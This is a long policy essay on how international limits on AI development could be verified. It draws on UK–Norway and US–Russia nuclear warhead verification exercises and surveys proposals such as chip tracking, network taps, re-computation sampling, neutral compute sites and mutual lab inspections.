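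The Geneva seismic experts also started with technical questions, but their governments had appointed them and could later use their monitoring design in a treaty. The Singapore participants had no such mandate. Singapore could still take a fairly small next step by asking American and Chinese researchers to run the same test on the same openly available model and agree on what result should count as dangerous. Negotiators of a limit would also have to agree on a threshold, but this exercise would not require either country to reveal a secret model.

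## Trials in which a non-nuclear state helped verify warheads

In 2007, scientists from Norway, a non-nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, began working with Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory on how such a state could confirm that another country had dismantled a warhead. Four Norwegian institutes took part in the project, called the UK–Norway Initiative, and VERTIC, a non-governmental verification organisation, sent independent observers. Before the initiative, nuclear-armed states had mostly handled such checks themselves, as the Norwegian defence research institute FFI (2010) noted.

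Inspectors can't weigh or sample the plutonium in a warhead, as they would the material at a civilian nuclear plant, because its mass, shape and exact composition would help someone design a bomb. They therefore have to reach a conclusion without most of the usual evidence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed members to help others get the bomb and forbids the other members to seek or receive such help, so a leak could put both the host and the inspector in breach.

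### A mock bomb in Norway

The first two exercises took place in Norway, in December 2008 and June 2009. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) explained in their joint report that they swapped roles to reduce the risk of a leak. Norwegians played Torland, a nuclear-armed state with ten remaining "Odin" bombs. British experts played inspectors from Luvania, a non-nuclear state that Torland had invited to watch it dismantle one of the bombs. The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that emits gamma rays, instead of plutonium. The planners built Torland's weapons laboratory from parts that any such site might have, so the British did not have to describe a real one.

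In 2008 the inspectors toured the site and agreed with their hosts on what they could do there. The dismantling, in 2009, took several days. First the inspectors had the empty workshop swept with gamma and neutron detectors to check for hidden radioactive material, and watched the hosts' staff seal it. The hosts then brought in the bomb in a closed container. At each stage, they presented the bomb's core in a different sealed container, and a device with a coloured light confirmed that the declared material was inside. Inspectors checked every other container with ordinary detectors before it could leave. At the end they had the workshop swept again, and the core went into a monitored store. The aim was an unbroken chain of custody, a record that lets inspectors be sure the object in the store is the one they first saw.

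The hosts supplied the seals and could have kept duplicates, so the inspectors added glitter in a clear adhesive, which set in a random pattern that was very hard to copy. They photographed each seal and later switched between the old and new pictures on a screen, so any change would appear as movement.

The hosts used managed access to protect their secrets. They checked identities, took away phones and watches, covered sensitive equipment and read the inspectors' notes. They also had to consider what their answers would reveal in combination, since several harmless facts can add up to a secret. An AI company would have the same problem, because a data centre's chip count, power use and cabling together reveal much more about a model in training than any one of them does.

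The British inspectors concluded with high confidence that the declared object had gone through the declared process. But some seals had peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. The covers over the hosts' tools could have hidden a shielded container for smuggling material out. At times the inspectors outnumbered their hosts, and some could have taken measurements unsupervised. Both teams acknowledged "obvious weaknesses" but were still highly confident that they had met their obligations.

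Part of the explanation may be that the two teams became friendlier as the week went on. The inspectors also felt growing pressure to deliver what they had agreed, because they expected outside scrutiny. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a later paper by the two governments, adopts a distinction that researchers at King's College London drew between confidence, which is a judgement based on evidence, and trust, which is an expectation about someone's motives. Inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust for confidence. A coalition that had worked for years to bring about an AI treaty could easily make the same mistake.

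### A less helpful host

In December 2010 the exercise moved to a site of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, where staff set up a low-security building to resemble part of a weapons complex. This time the Norwegians were the inspectors, and several had experience of chemical weapons inspections or nuclear safeguards. The planners told the British hosts to put security first and to respond to requests instead of offering help. According to the official account, *The United Kingdom - Norway Initiative* (2012), the planners expected a more confrontational exercise and wanted to see how heavy security would affect an inspection.

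The Norwegians arrived expecting building plans, a full briefing and permission to confirm their location by GPS. The hosts refused all three and would not say how the weapon container was built. They allowed four inspectors into the building at a time, for at most 75 minutes. The inspectors had taken "facility" to mean the room that held the container, but the hosts meant the whole building, so changing into protective clothing took up much of the 75 minutes.

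The inspectors saw the container and completed their tasks, but they couldn't work out whether there was a route for removing material unseen, and they had little confidence in the results. Nobody had told the hosts to cheat, but the hosts' caution alone was enough to prevent the inspectors from ruling it out.

Operators of American and Chinese data centres would probably behave more like these hosts than like the helpful ones of 2009. Norway and Britain recommended making several preparatory visits, and agreeing on procedures and definitions long before an inspection. A coalition could work on definitions now, such as whether "data centre" includes a backup site across the road, because no government has to open a building for that discussion.

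### A device that both sides must trust

The device with the coloured light is an information barrier. It measures something secret, compares the measurement with an agreed standard, and shows only whether the object passes. In the British–Norwegian version, a germanium detector records the energies of the gamma rays from a closed container. A small computer checks whether they match the declared material, turns on a green or a red light, and erases the data.

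The test for plutonium measures the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, two isotopes that emit gamma rays of different energies. Weapons plutonium contains much more plutonium-239 than plutonium-240. If the agreed minimum ratio is ten to one, a sample with 93% plutonium-239 and 6% plutonium-240 (a ratio of 15.5) gets a green light, as does one with 95% and 4% (almost 24). Material from a power reactor, with perhaps 60% and 25%, gets a red light. The inspector learns that the first two samples are weapons grade but cannot see the difference between them, which the host wants to hide.

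The host must be certain that the device will not leak the full measurement, which it might do by secretly storing it or by signalling it through the time the light takes to come on. The inspector must be certain that the host has not rigged the device to show green whatever is in the container. Either side could protect itself by supplying the device and keeping it afterwards, but this would leave the other side unprotected.

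Norway and Britain tried to get round this by designing the device together, and each built a prototype. They used standard commercial parts in separate modules, so that inspectors could ask for any module to be swapped and take the original away to examine. Even after a measurement, inspectors could examine everything except the module that had processed the secret data. The team also wrote the software in both Ada, which people can read fairly easily, and assembly code, which is close to the instructions the chip carries out, to learn which was easier to check.

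Random selection can also help. In 2010, the Norwegians picked two sets of seals at random from the hosts' supply, took one away to dismantle, and had the hosts use the other. Suppose that a host supplies ten devices, and the inspector randomly chooses five to dismantle and one of the rest to use. If the host has rigged one device, there is a 50% chance that the inspector will find it and only a 10% chance that it will be the one in use. If the host has rigged three, the chance that a rigged device is used without any being discovered falls to 5%.

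These figures assume that examination always reveals tampering and that the host can't switch devices after the inspector chooses. The UK-Norway Initiative recorded that in the 2010 exercise, both teams lost sight of the chosen seals at some points on the way to the container.

Checking equipment can also cause disputes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes an exercise in which the hosts wanted an equal part in authenticating the equipment, partly because a mistake could lead to a false finding against them. The inspectors thought the hosts were intruding, and the hosts began to doubt the inspectors' sincerity when they were turned away. An honest host has good reason to want a say in how the device works, especially if a failed reading could end a treaty.

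### What the device measured

In the 2009 exercise, the information barrier only had to recognise cobalt. It gave the right answer all four times, but this was an easy test because nobody was trying to cheat. In autumn 2012 the team used the device to measure plutonium samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, with European inspectors present. They then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and in 2014 tried it on internationally recognised reference samples. Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021) applied the method to used reactor fuel in *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*.

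None of these tests used a warhead. In 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom still called the device a research tool, and were unsure how to interpret its results when the inspectors did not know what was in the container. Only states that own warheads seem to have worked on real ones. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017) lists a warhead measurement campaign, but that programme's only two members were nuclear-armed.

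Even a perfect information barrier would not solve what Norway and the United Kingdom call the initialisation problem, which is establishing that the object is a warhead in the first place. A green light means that the container holds the right kind of plutonium, but a cheating host could put in a spare lump and keep the warhead. Torland gave the inspectors documents with dates and serial numbers, but the inspectors had to trust Torland to rely on them. In their 2010 report, the two governments concluded that a non-nuclear state could help maintain the chain of custody, but its role in initialisation was unclear.

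Testing AI models before release raises the same difficulty. Inspectors might follow a model through every test and never learn that the developer had a more capable one elsewhere. Chain of custody also achieves less with software. A bomb's core in a monitored store cannot also be in a missile, but a government that deletes a model in front of witnesses may have kept a copy.

### The United States, Russia and the IAEA

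The British and Norwegian hosts and inspectors trusted each other, so the best comparison for a project between rivals is the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002. In that project, the United States, Russia and the IAEA studied how the agency could monitor material from dismantled weapons without learning classified information about it. Russia proposed the initiative, and experts from all three parties usually met five times a year.

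Thomas Shea, who ran the agency's office for the project, describes in *The Trilateral Initiative* four levels of ambition that the experts considered. The lowest was to accept only material that was no longer secret. The second was to accept material in its secret shape without trying to prove that it was part of a warhead. The third was to confirm that an object was a warhead of a particular model, and the fourth was to start monitoring when the warhead came off its missile. The experts chose the second, which was difficult but avoided the initialisation problem.

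The experts settled on three questions: whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons grade, and whether its mass was above a minimum set for each site. The device would measure gamma rays to answer the first two. For the third, it would also count neutrons, because their number and timing depend on the mass of plutonium. The experts completed the method only for plutonium, although the project was also meant to cover highly enriched uranium.

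To decide how many containers to check, the experts assumed that losing about 1% of the monitored stock could be strategically important. An AI agreement would need a similar threshold for missing chips, and 1% might be too high. One per cent of three million chips is 30,000, which is enough to complete a training run of 10^26 calculations in about 100 days.

Equipment remained a problem because each government would use secret methods to examine any equipment the IAEA supplied, and might reject it without giving a reason or even returning it (Mayhew 2021, *Verification Is Possible*). The experts agreed that all three parties should design, build and test the equipment together. They didn't settle what would count as making the material permanently unusable for weapons, or agree on an official budget, although one unofficial estimate was only $10 million a year.

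By November 2001 the United States and Russia had almost agreed on a model treaty with the IAEA, and experts had largely worked out how to begin at one storage site in each country. The new administrations of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin were less interested. In 2002 the two governments declared the study a success and ended it before the IAEA had inspected anything under the new system.

Mayhew mainly blames bad timing, since political support ran out before the technical work was finished. He also points out that calling the project a feasibility study made it easy to abandon. Neither government had to decide whether to let the inspectors in, so the initiative is better evidence that rivals will design checks with an outsider than that they will accept inspection.

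American and Russian laboratories continued without the IAEA. They built a large box that measured plutonium behind an information barrier and shut down if anyone opened it. In 2009 they demonstrated it to the satisfaction of Russian security officials, so rivals could evidently agree on such a device. But the IAEA had not helped finish it and would have had to authenticate it separately before using it.

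### Sweden and the United States join

In 2015 Britain and Norway formed a larger group, the Quad, with Sweden and the United States. In October 2017 its members held an exercise called LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons storage base in England. According to the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018), the exercise covered the stage between a warhead's removal from service and its arrival for dismantling. Inspectors also practised checking whether the host's inventory of the site was complete. This check is closer to the problem of undeclared compute than tracking a known object is.

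Sweden did not join NATO until March 2024, according to Breaking Defense (2025), but all four countries were allies by the time of that year's exercise at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. About 40 people took part, in a disused building that stood in for a weapons plant. DSA (2024), Norway's nuclear safety regulator, reported that the exercise added continuous monitoring to check that nobody was secretly making or maintaining weapons between visits. An AI inspectorate would need something similar, because a company can switch a data centre from permitted work to a forbidden training run as soon as the inspectors leave.

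Other countries have joined the research. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification had 30 member countries and the European Union by 2024, according to Switzerland and the United States' *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024). A UN group of scientific and technical experts is to start work on nuclear disarmament verification in January 2027, according to Norway's *NPT* statement to the treaty's 2026 review conference. China has accepted verification in principle. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Positions and views of the Government of China* (2025) describes effective verification as a way to make compliance with disarmament treaties more credible, but does not commit Beijing to opening any site.

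### What carries over to AI

The Norwegians were able to help design a device for measuring something they weren't allowed to know because much of the engineering doesn't depend on what the secret is. Their British colleagues credited them with challenging long-standing opinions. A middle power such as South Korea would have an easier start on AI checks. No treaty forbids it to own AI chips or train models, so its engineers could test a device on real training runs and wouldn't need a stand-in like the cobalt. But a training run has no natural signature like plutonium's radiation, so they would have to find another measurement that a developer couldn't easily fake.

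The exercises are much weaker evidence about whether rivals would accept an outsider. Britain and Norway were allies, the treaty was imaginary, and neither country would have lost anything if an inspection had gone badly. Delegates at a workshop the two governments held in London in 2011 noted that participants from more varied backgrounds and cultures might have produced different results. Britain also chose every secret it put at risk, whereas a US–China agreement would be useful only if inspectors could go to places the hosts would prefer to keep closed.

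Time is another difficulty. The UK–Norway team took five years to get from its first meetings to a test on real plutonium, and the Trilateral Initiative lasted six years without an inspection. Plutonium stayed the same over those years, but the leading AI chip designers release a new generation every year or two, so a device that took five years to develop would have to work on chips that did not exist when the project began.

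## Engineering studies of how an outside body could verify AI limits

An AI training run produces heat, network traffic and a large electricity bill, but so does most other data-centre work. Since 2024, several research groups have designed ways to find out what AI chips are doing without exposing a company's models, though most of these designs exist only on paper. Many of the designers also want AI development to slow down, which gives them a reason to be optimistic about verification, but they are fairly frank about what doesn't work yet.

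### What inspectors would have to check

If the United States and China capped the compute used in each training run and required safety tests before release, inspectors would need to find out where each country's AI chips were and what they were doing. They would also need to check whether companies were running the models they had declared and tested, and whether undeclared compute existed elsewhere.

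*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors check that a developer produced its declared models and outputs as it says it did, and that the models have the required properties. They must then rule out undeclared work, whether it uses unexplained chip time in known data centres, a hidden data centre, or a large, scattered collection of chips. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and it acknowledges that a compute cap might do little for safety even if every country kept to it.

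A treaty could demand much more than a cap. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, lists claims to verify that include the safety measures a developer has applied and the ways people use a model after its release. Each addition would require inspectors to see more of a company's work.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify rules on data centre computations but could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to be limited even then, for technical and political reasons.

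### Counting the chips

The simplest method is inspection in person. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that no chips leave. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that campaigns against building superhuman AI. They recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, partly because only a few companies make advanced chips and partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites.

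Inspectors from neutral countries could count chips well. The work requires little knowledge of AI, and a Brazilian inspector would be less alarming than an American one in a building that also serves the Chinese army. Companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are also essential to the chip supply chain, so their production and sales records would help establish how many chips exist. But China has its own chip factories, and inspectors would need their records too.

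Chips could also report their locations by answering signals from servers around the world. A signal in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 200 kilometres from the server. Each chip proves its identity with a secret key, so anyone who extracts the key can have another machine answer in the chip's place. A coalition could run the servers, although some would have to be inside the United States and China to give useful locations.

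Even a very good count of chips might miss many of them. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If there were ten million chips, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000, about five times as many as a developer would need to reach 10^26 calculations in 100 days. The danger would depend on whether one government had most of the missing chips or thousands of small owners had a few each.

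### Recording traffic and electricity use

Inspectors could find out what the chips are doing by recording the data that enters and leaves a data centre. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, proposes devices called network taps that copy the traffic and calculate a hash of it. A hash is a short string calculated from the data. Even a slight change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can recover the data from the hash. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. The inspectors can later choose some hashes and ask for the matching data, and the operator can't substitute an innocent version because its hash would be different.

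The tap has access to all the data, so the operator has to be sure that it sends out only hashes. In Cankaya's design, a glass splitter in the outgoing cable gives the operator a copy of whatever the tap sends. The operator calculates the same hashes and compares them with the copy. A splitter is just fused strands of glass, which either side can examine under a microscope. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway device that works on a similar principle, in which processors that aren't trusted by both sides check each other's work.

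An earlier research note, Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, puts the cost of taps at the edge of a data centre at less than 0.01% of the cost of the site. The taps are best suited to monitoring models that answer users' questions, because the questions and answers have to cross the site's boundary. Training is harder to monitor because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data with each other. Inspectors would have to enclose the whole cluster or install much faster taps inside it. An operator might also try to send data past the taps by radio or along power lines. Cankaya thinks engineers could realistically reduce these leaks to less than a few kilobits per second, but not to zero.

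Electricity meters are less intrusive, and inspectors could use them to check whether the declared work accounts for all the power used. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would identify a training run if a government was trying to disguise it. They consider a limit on cable capacity more promising. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast connections to each other but only a slow one to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a larger training run. This would need only small changes to existing equipment, plus regular inspections to check that nobody had added a cable.

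A third party adds little to the recording, because both governments can store the hashes and neither learns any secrets from them. It could be more useful for maintenance, because AI chips often fail and every repair is an opportunity to tamper with the equipment. Harack and colleagues warn that an inspector might have to be present for each repair. Resident technicians from a middle power could do this, so neither government would have to let its rival's staff live beside its data centres.

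### Re-running a sample of the work

The most informative check is to repeat some of the declared computation and see whether it gives the same result. During training, the developer would save a copy of the model at regular intervals and give the inspectors a hash of each copy, along with hashes of the code and training data. After the run, the inspectors would choose some of the intervals at random. A separate cluster of chips would start from the model saved at the beginning of each chosen interval, repeat the calculations and compare the result with the next saved model.

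If a fraction p of the segments is false and the inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose that a run used 10^27 operations in 10,000 equal segments, and that 1% of the segments are false. Checking 300 segments would give about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one false segment. Each segment took 10^23 operations, so the check would take 3 × 10^25 operations. A chip that completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second does about 10^21 in 30 days, so a coalition would need about 29,000 chips to finish in that time. The table applies the same calculation to other samples.

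| Segments re-run | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false | Chips needed for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 9,600 |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 29,000 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 96,000 |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 290,000 |

(The formula slightly understates the chance of detection when the sample is a large part of the run.)

The percentages don't depend on the size of the run, so checking 300 segments is as effective for a huge run as for a small one. The number of chips needed for the checks does depend on the size of each segment. If the developer divided the same run into 100,000 segments, 300 checks would need only about 2,900 chips. However, a full saved copy of a trillion-parameter model might take up 14 terabytes, so the developer would have to store 1.4 million terabytes of copies or be able to recreate them on request.

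This example assumes that the developer submitted its hashes before the inspectors chose the sample, that the cluster can run the developer's software at the stated speed, and that a check always recognises a false segment. The last assumption was doubtful until recently because two honest runs can give slightly different results. Chips round off numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can vary with the order of the calculations. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce this rounding exactly. The paper covers inference, in which a finished model produces answers. Exact matching may be harder for large training runs, which involve many more chips that have to combine their results.

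The treaty would also need to define how much cheating is enough to matter. In the example, 0.1% of the run is 10^24 operations, the level at which a MIRI draft treaty would ban training altogether. A developer that hid this much computation among the declared segments would have about a three-in-four chance of passing a 300-segment check.

Re-running can't detect anything at a hidden site, because the inspectors choose their sample from the segments that the developer has declared. A government could train one model honestly at a known site and a forbidden one in a converted factory, and all 300 checks would pass. Checking all 10,000 segments would give the same result. A coalition with a large cluster would still depend on chip counts, intelligence and informants to find undeclared compute.

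The two governments could choose the sample without a neutral party. The inspecting government could choose it, or each government could seal a number from 0 to 9,999. They would then open both numbers, add them and use the last four digits of the sum to choose the sample. If either government had picked its number at random, the result would be random too. A government that refused to open its number would fail the check.

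### A computing site on neutral soil

To repeat a computation, the cluster needs the model, code and data, which the developer wants to protect. Both sides would therefore have to trust the cluster's computers, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Harack and colleagues, who give the most detailed proposal for a middle-power role, suggest putting the computers in a neutral country.

The United States and China would design and monitor the site together, and nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. The inspected country would encrypt its data and send it to the site, which would confirm that the data matched the hashes. The other country would supply tests, which it might also want to keep secret. The site's computers would run the tests, report whether the work complied with the rules, and then delete the data. Each government might have the right to wipe or destroy the site's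 memory if it feared an attack.

The host country would provide land and electricity, and its government would not be closely aligned with either side. Harack and colleagues think the host would gain little, if any, diplomatic or military power, especially if several countries had sites and no host could demand concessions by threatening to close one. They add that a host could seize a site by force, so the US and Chinese governments would have to plan for that.

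Theft is a more immediate danger. In the example above, the 300 saved models would fill about 210 hard disks of 20 terabytes each, and a thief would need only one model. A superpower, a criminal group or the host itself might try to steal one. Harack and colleagues write that construction could start right away, but some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. The cluster itself would also need monitoring, since 29,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days.

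The same report suggests a more ambitious use for neutral sites. The United States and China could gradually move some of their ordinary AI work there, in step with each other. Inspectors would have fewer places to visit, and a government that left the agreement would risk losing its chips at those sites. That risk would make each government's promise more credible, but it might also deter a government from joining, particularly one determined to keep its lead.

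In Cankaya's design, sensitive data never leaves the inspected data centre, even in encrypted form. The re-running takes place in a sealed room on three small clusters, one trusted by the inspected country, one by the inspecting country and one by a third party. All three receive the same inputs, and no output leaves the room unless their results match. One cluster for each government could be enough, but if their results differed, a third would give some indication of which was wrong.

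The third party wouldn't have to make its own AI chips. A small, simple device that it trusted could send the calculation to an ordinary AI chip, withhold the developer's declared answer, and then compare that answer with the chip's. A faulty or rigged chip could pass only by doing the calculation correctly, because it would have no access to the declared answer. Several middle powers could probably build such a device with older manufacturing methods.

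The choice between these designs depends largely on where a leak is more likely. Sending data abroad creates a new opportunity for theft, but a few well-guarded neutral sites might be safer than a sealed room in every data centre. Cankaya acknowledges that the sealed rooms might be less safe and leaves open which arrangement governments would accept. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* suggests other ways to avoid needing a neutral site. The inspected country could repeat the work inside an enclosure that the inspectors control, or the inspectors could repeat it inside one that the inspected country controls.

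Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually make both the site and the room unnecessary, because Washington could check a Chinese proof on its own computers. Such a proof is a calculation that lets one party prove a statement, for instance that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the information behind it. Harack and colleagues consider these proofs impractical at scale because they take so much computing. Cankaya is more hopeful, because inspectors would need proofs only for a small sample. Using published results for a fairly small model, Cankaya estimates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the fleet's answers broke the rules. But current proofs don't reproduce the rounding of real AI chips, and the leading models are far larger than the one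 behind this estimate.

### Making and testing the devices

Recent AI chips, including NVIDIA's H100, already have a feature that could be used for monitoring. It is called confidential computing, and it protects data while the chip is working on it and can prove which program the chip ran. In principle, this could show that a company was using the model it had tested. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a powerful government. New features would take years to reach enough data centres, and inspectors can't check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

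Governments have good reason to be suspicious of security technology from other countries. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They propose that an international body could oversee a security device attached to each AI chip. Engineers from different countries could design the device together and justify every choice, or rival blocs could each supply a processor and the device would lock unless the two processors agreed. Countries outside both blocs could trust the second version as long as they didn't think the blocs were colluding.

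Aarne and Petrie would also have randomly chosen testing centres examine perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the testers would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. This would help against a plan that requires thousands of tampered devices, such as secret training, but a thief who needs to compromise only one device to copy a valuable model would face just a 0.1% chance of detection.

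Middle powers could run the testing centres, which would be more credible than a centre in Washington or Beijing. They could also host what Harack and colleagues call a hardware verification facility, where engineers from both sides examine the same device at the same time so that neither can secretly alter it.

Cankaya is much less optimistic about shared electronics and advises researchers to give such devices low priority. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both rivals could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple designs. Researchers have also shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture without adding any circuitry, by a change almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. In Cankaya's system, each side trusts only its own electronics, and the two sides share only simple parts such as glass fibre.

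The practical tests are still small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot system with network taps and re-computation on one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has put monitoring equipment on server racks in a research cluster, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat it. That team has authority over the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Amodo sells this kind of engineering, so the independent attacks are more useful evidence than Amodo's own confidence. Middle powers could fund more of these attacks now, because a team doesn't need US or Chinese permission to attack equipment in its own laboratory.

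### Informants and intelligence agencies

The best way to find a hidden site is through the people who know about it. A secret project with tens of thousands of chips needs engineers, electricians and managers, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple and ready to use, and both have precedents. They can't say how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or good at lying those people are.

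A neutral office might make it less risky to report violations. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret data centre to the American government would risk an espionage charge. Reporting it to an office that Beijing had agreed to by treaty would at least be legal on paper, and the office's host country could offer the engineer and their family somewhere to live. Beijing could still punish relatives who stayed behind, so it's hard to know how many people would come forward.

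Governments already use national technical means and don't need a rival's permission to do so. Baker and colleagues point out that the resulting evidence is hard for third parties to verify. Few middle powers could collect much of it on their own, but an inspectorate could visit a site that an intelligence agency had identified and report what was there.

### When the results don't match

A check can fail because the data came from a forbidden model, but also because a chip malfunctioned or a technician recorded the wrong software version. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If honest work failed one check in a million, a million checks would produce about one false alarm daily. Governments that treated every false alarm as a violation would soon abandon the treaty, but if they got used to ignoring failed checks, a cheater could blame a malfunction.

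Cankaya proposes identifying common errors in advance and agreeing on a series of steps, each revealing more information, that ends with a finding of either a technical fault or deliberate cheating. The working paper doesn't specify the steps or who would take them. This is the clearest opportunity for neutral experts, because automatic checks have failed by this stage and somebody has to examine the evidence.

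Harack and colleagues describe how such experts might enter a sealed neutral site, study only the material that the inspected country had agreed to show, and report only whether it had complied. For extra security, they might signal the result with a flag visible from far outside the building. Microsoft and Huawei set a partial precedent by letting government experts examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms. But the experts' memories can't be wiped like a computer's, so they might have to accept a ban of several years on working for governments or AI companies. In an extreme case they might live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues think would be unworkable in most situations.

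The other government would have to accept the experts' answer without seeing the evidence, so their home countries would matter a great deal. The two governments might accept a panel more readily if each had approved every member and the panel had already handled many minor faults without favouring anyone.

### Inspectors from the two superpowers

A bilateral treaty may be simplest to verify without third parties. Harack and colleagues note that international institutions are most valuable for complicated cooperation among three or more states, though they take no position on whether AI agreements need one.

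In late July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. About a week later, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argued that the US and Chinese governments didn't need to wait for new tools. It proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies.

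The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change them. Many companies already record this information for their own purposes. The inspectors could also question employees, visit data centres and use AI agents to search the records for signs of a violation. With this access, they could enforce rules that can't be enforced by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves, or a limit on how much a model may improve through further training after its initial run.

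One objection is that inspectors would learn how to build their rival's models. According to the article, these secrets already leak, because employees change jobs and talk, and governments can bribe insiders or break into company networks. Inspections would still increase the risk, because stealing a secret takes time and may fail, whereas inspectors would have a legal right to read the files every day. The country that was ahead would also lose more, and American officials have repeatedly said they want to keep their lead.

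The article compares its proposal to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's nuclear warheads. Those inspectors couldn't read the engineers' notes on how to build a warhead, but Whole-Lab Inspection would give inspectors the equivalent notes for AI. Inspectors from middle powers could have the same access with less risk that a rival would receive everything they saw. However, they would become very attractive targets for US and Chinese intelligence services. To find hidden projects, the proposal relies on chip sales records, satellite images and electricity data, so it has much the same blind spot as the technical designs.

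*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from MIRI that would go much further. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Several existing models exceed the higher limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 operations. The treaty would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. At the speed in the earlier example, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the higher one.

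The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's executive council, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. The treaty would explicitly support each superpower's own efforts to verify compliance. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips, and intelligence agencies and police forces would help find undeclared chips through sales records, power use, informants and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues argue that this structure reflects who holds power, and that a small council could change the rules quickly as the technology developed. They accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't currently exist.

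The AI Futures Project's Plan A also relies on the United States and China to inspect each other. Both would move their chips to licensed data centres, and each could send auditors to the other's. Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, whereas Harack and colleagues allow for five years of serious effort.

An important advantage of these plans over a neutral inspectorate is that each government would see the evidence itself and wouldn't have to trust another country's verdict. The plans would work best if leaders feared an AI disaster more than the loss of commercial and military secrets. Leaders who were more afraid of leaks would have a stronger reason to pay for neutral inspectors and sealed rooms. MIRI's draft would also let the council admit other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. A country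 that makes essential chip equipment might get a seat on that basis, whether or not anyone considered it neutral.

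## What middle powers can test and compute today

Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the best-equipped testing body available to a middle-power coalition. The British government set it up in November 2023 to test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. The institute reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it has priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

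### The national institutes

By October 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 models, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It publishes many of its results and gives away its testing software, Inspect. Several other national institutes already use Inspect (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Testers in Seoul, Singapore or Beijing could use it to repeat a British test.

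The other institutes are much smaller. Japan's opened in February 2024 and had about 30 staff in late 2025, when the government planned to double that number. South Korea's opened in November 2024 with plans for a similar size. Singapore gave the job to a university research centre it founded in 2022 with S$50 million. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years, which per year is less than a tenth of what Britain spends.

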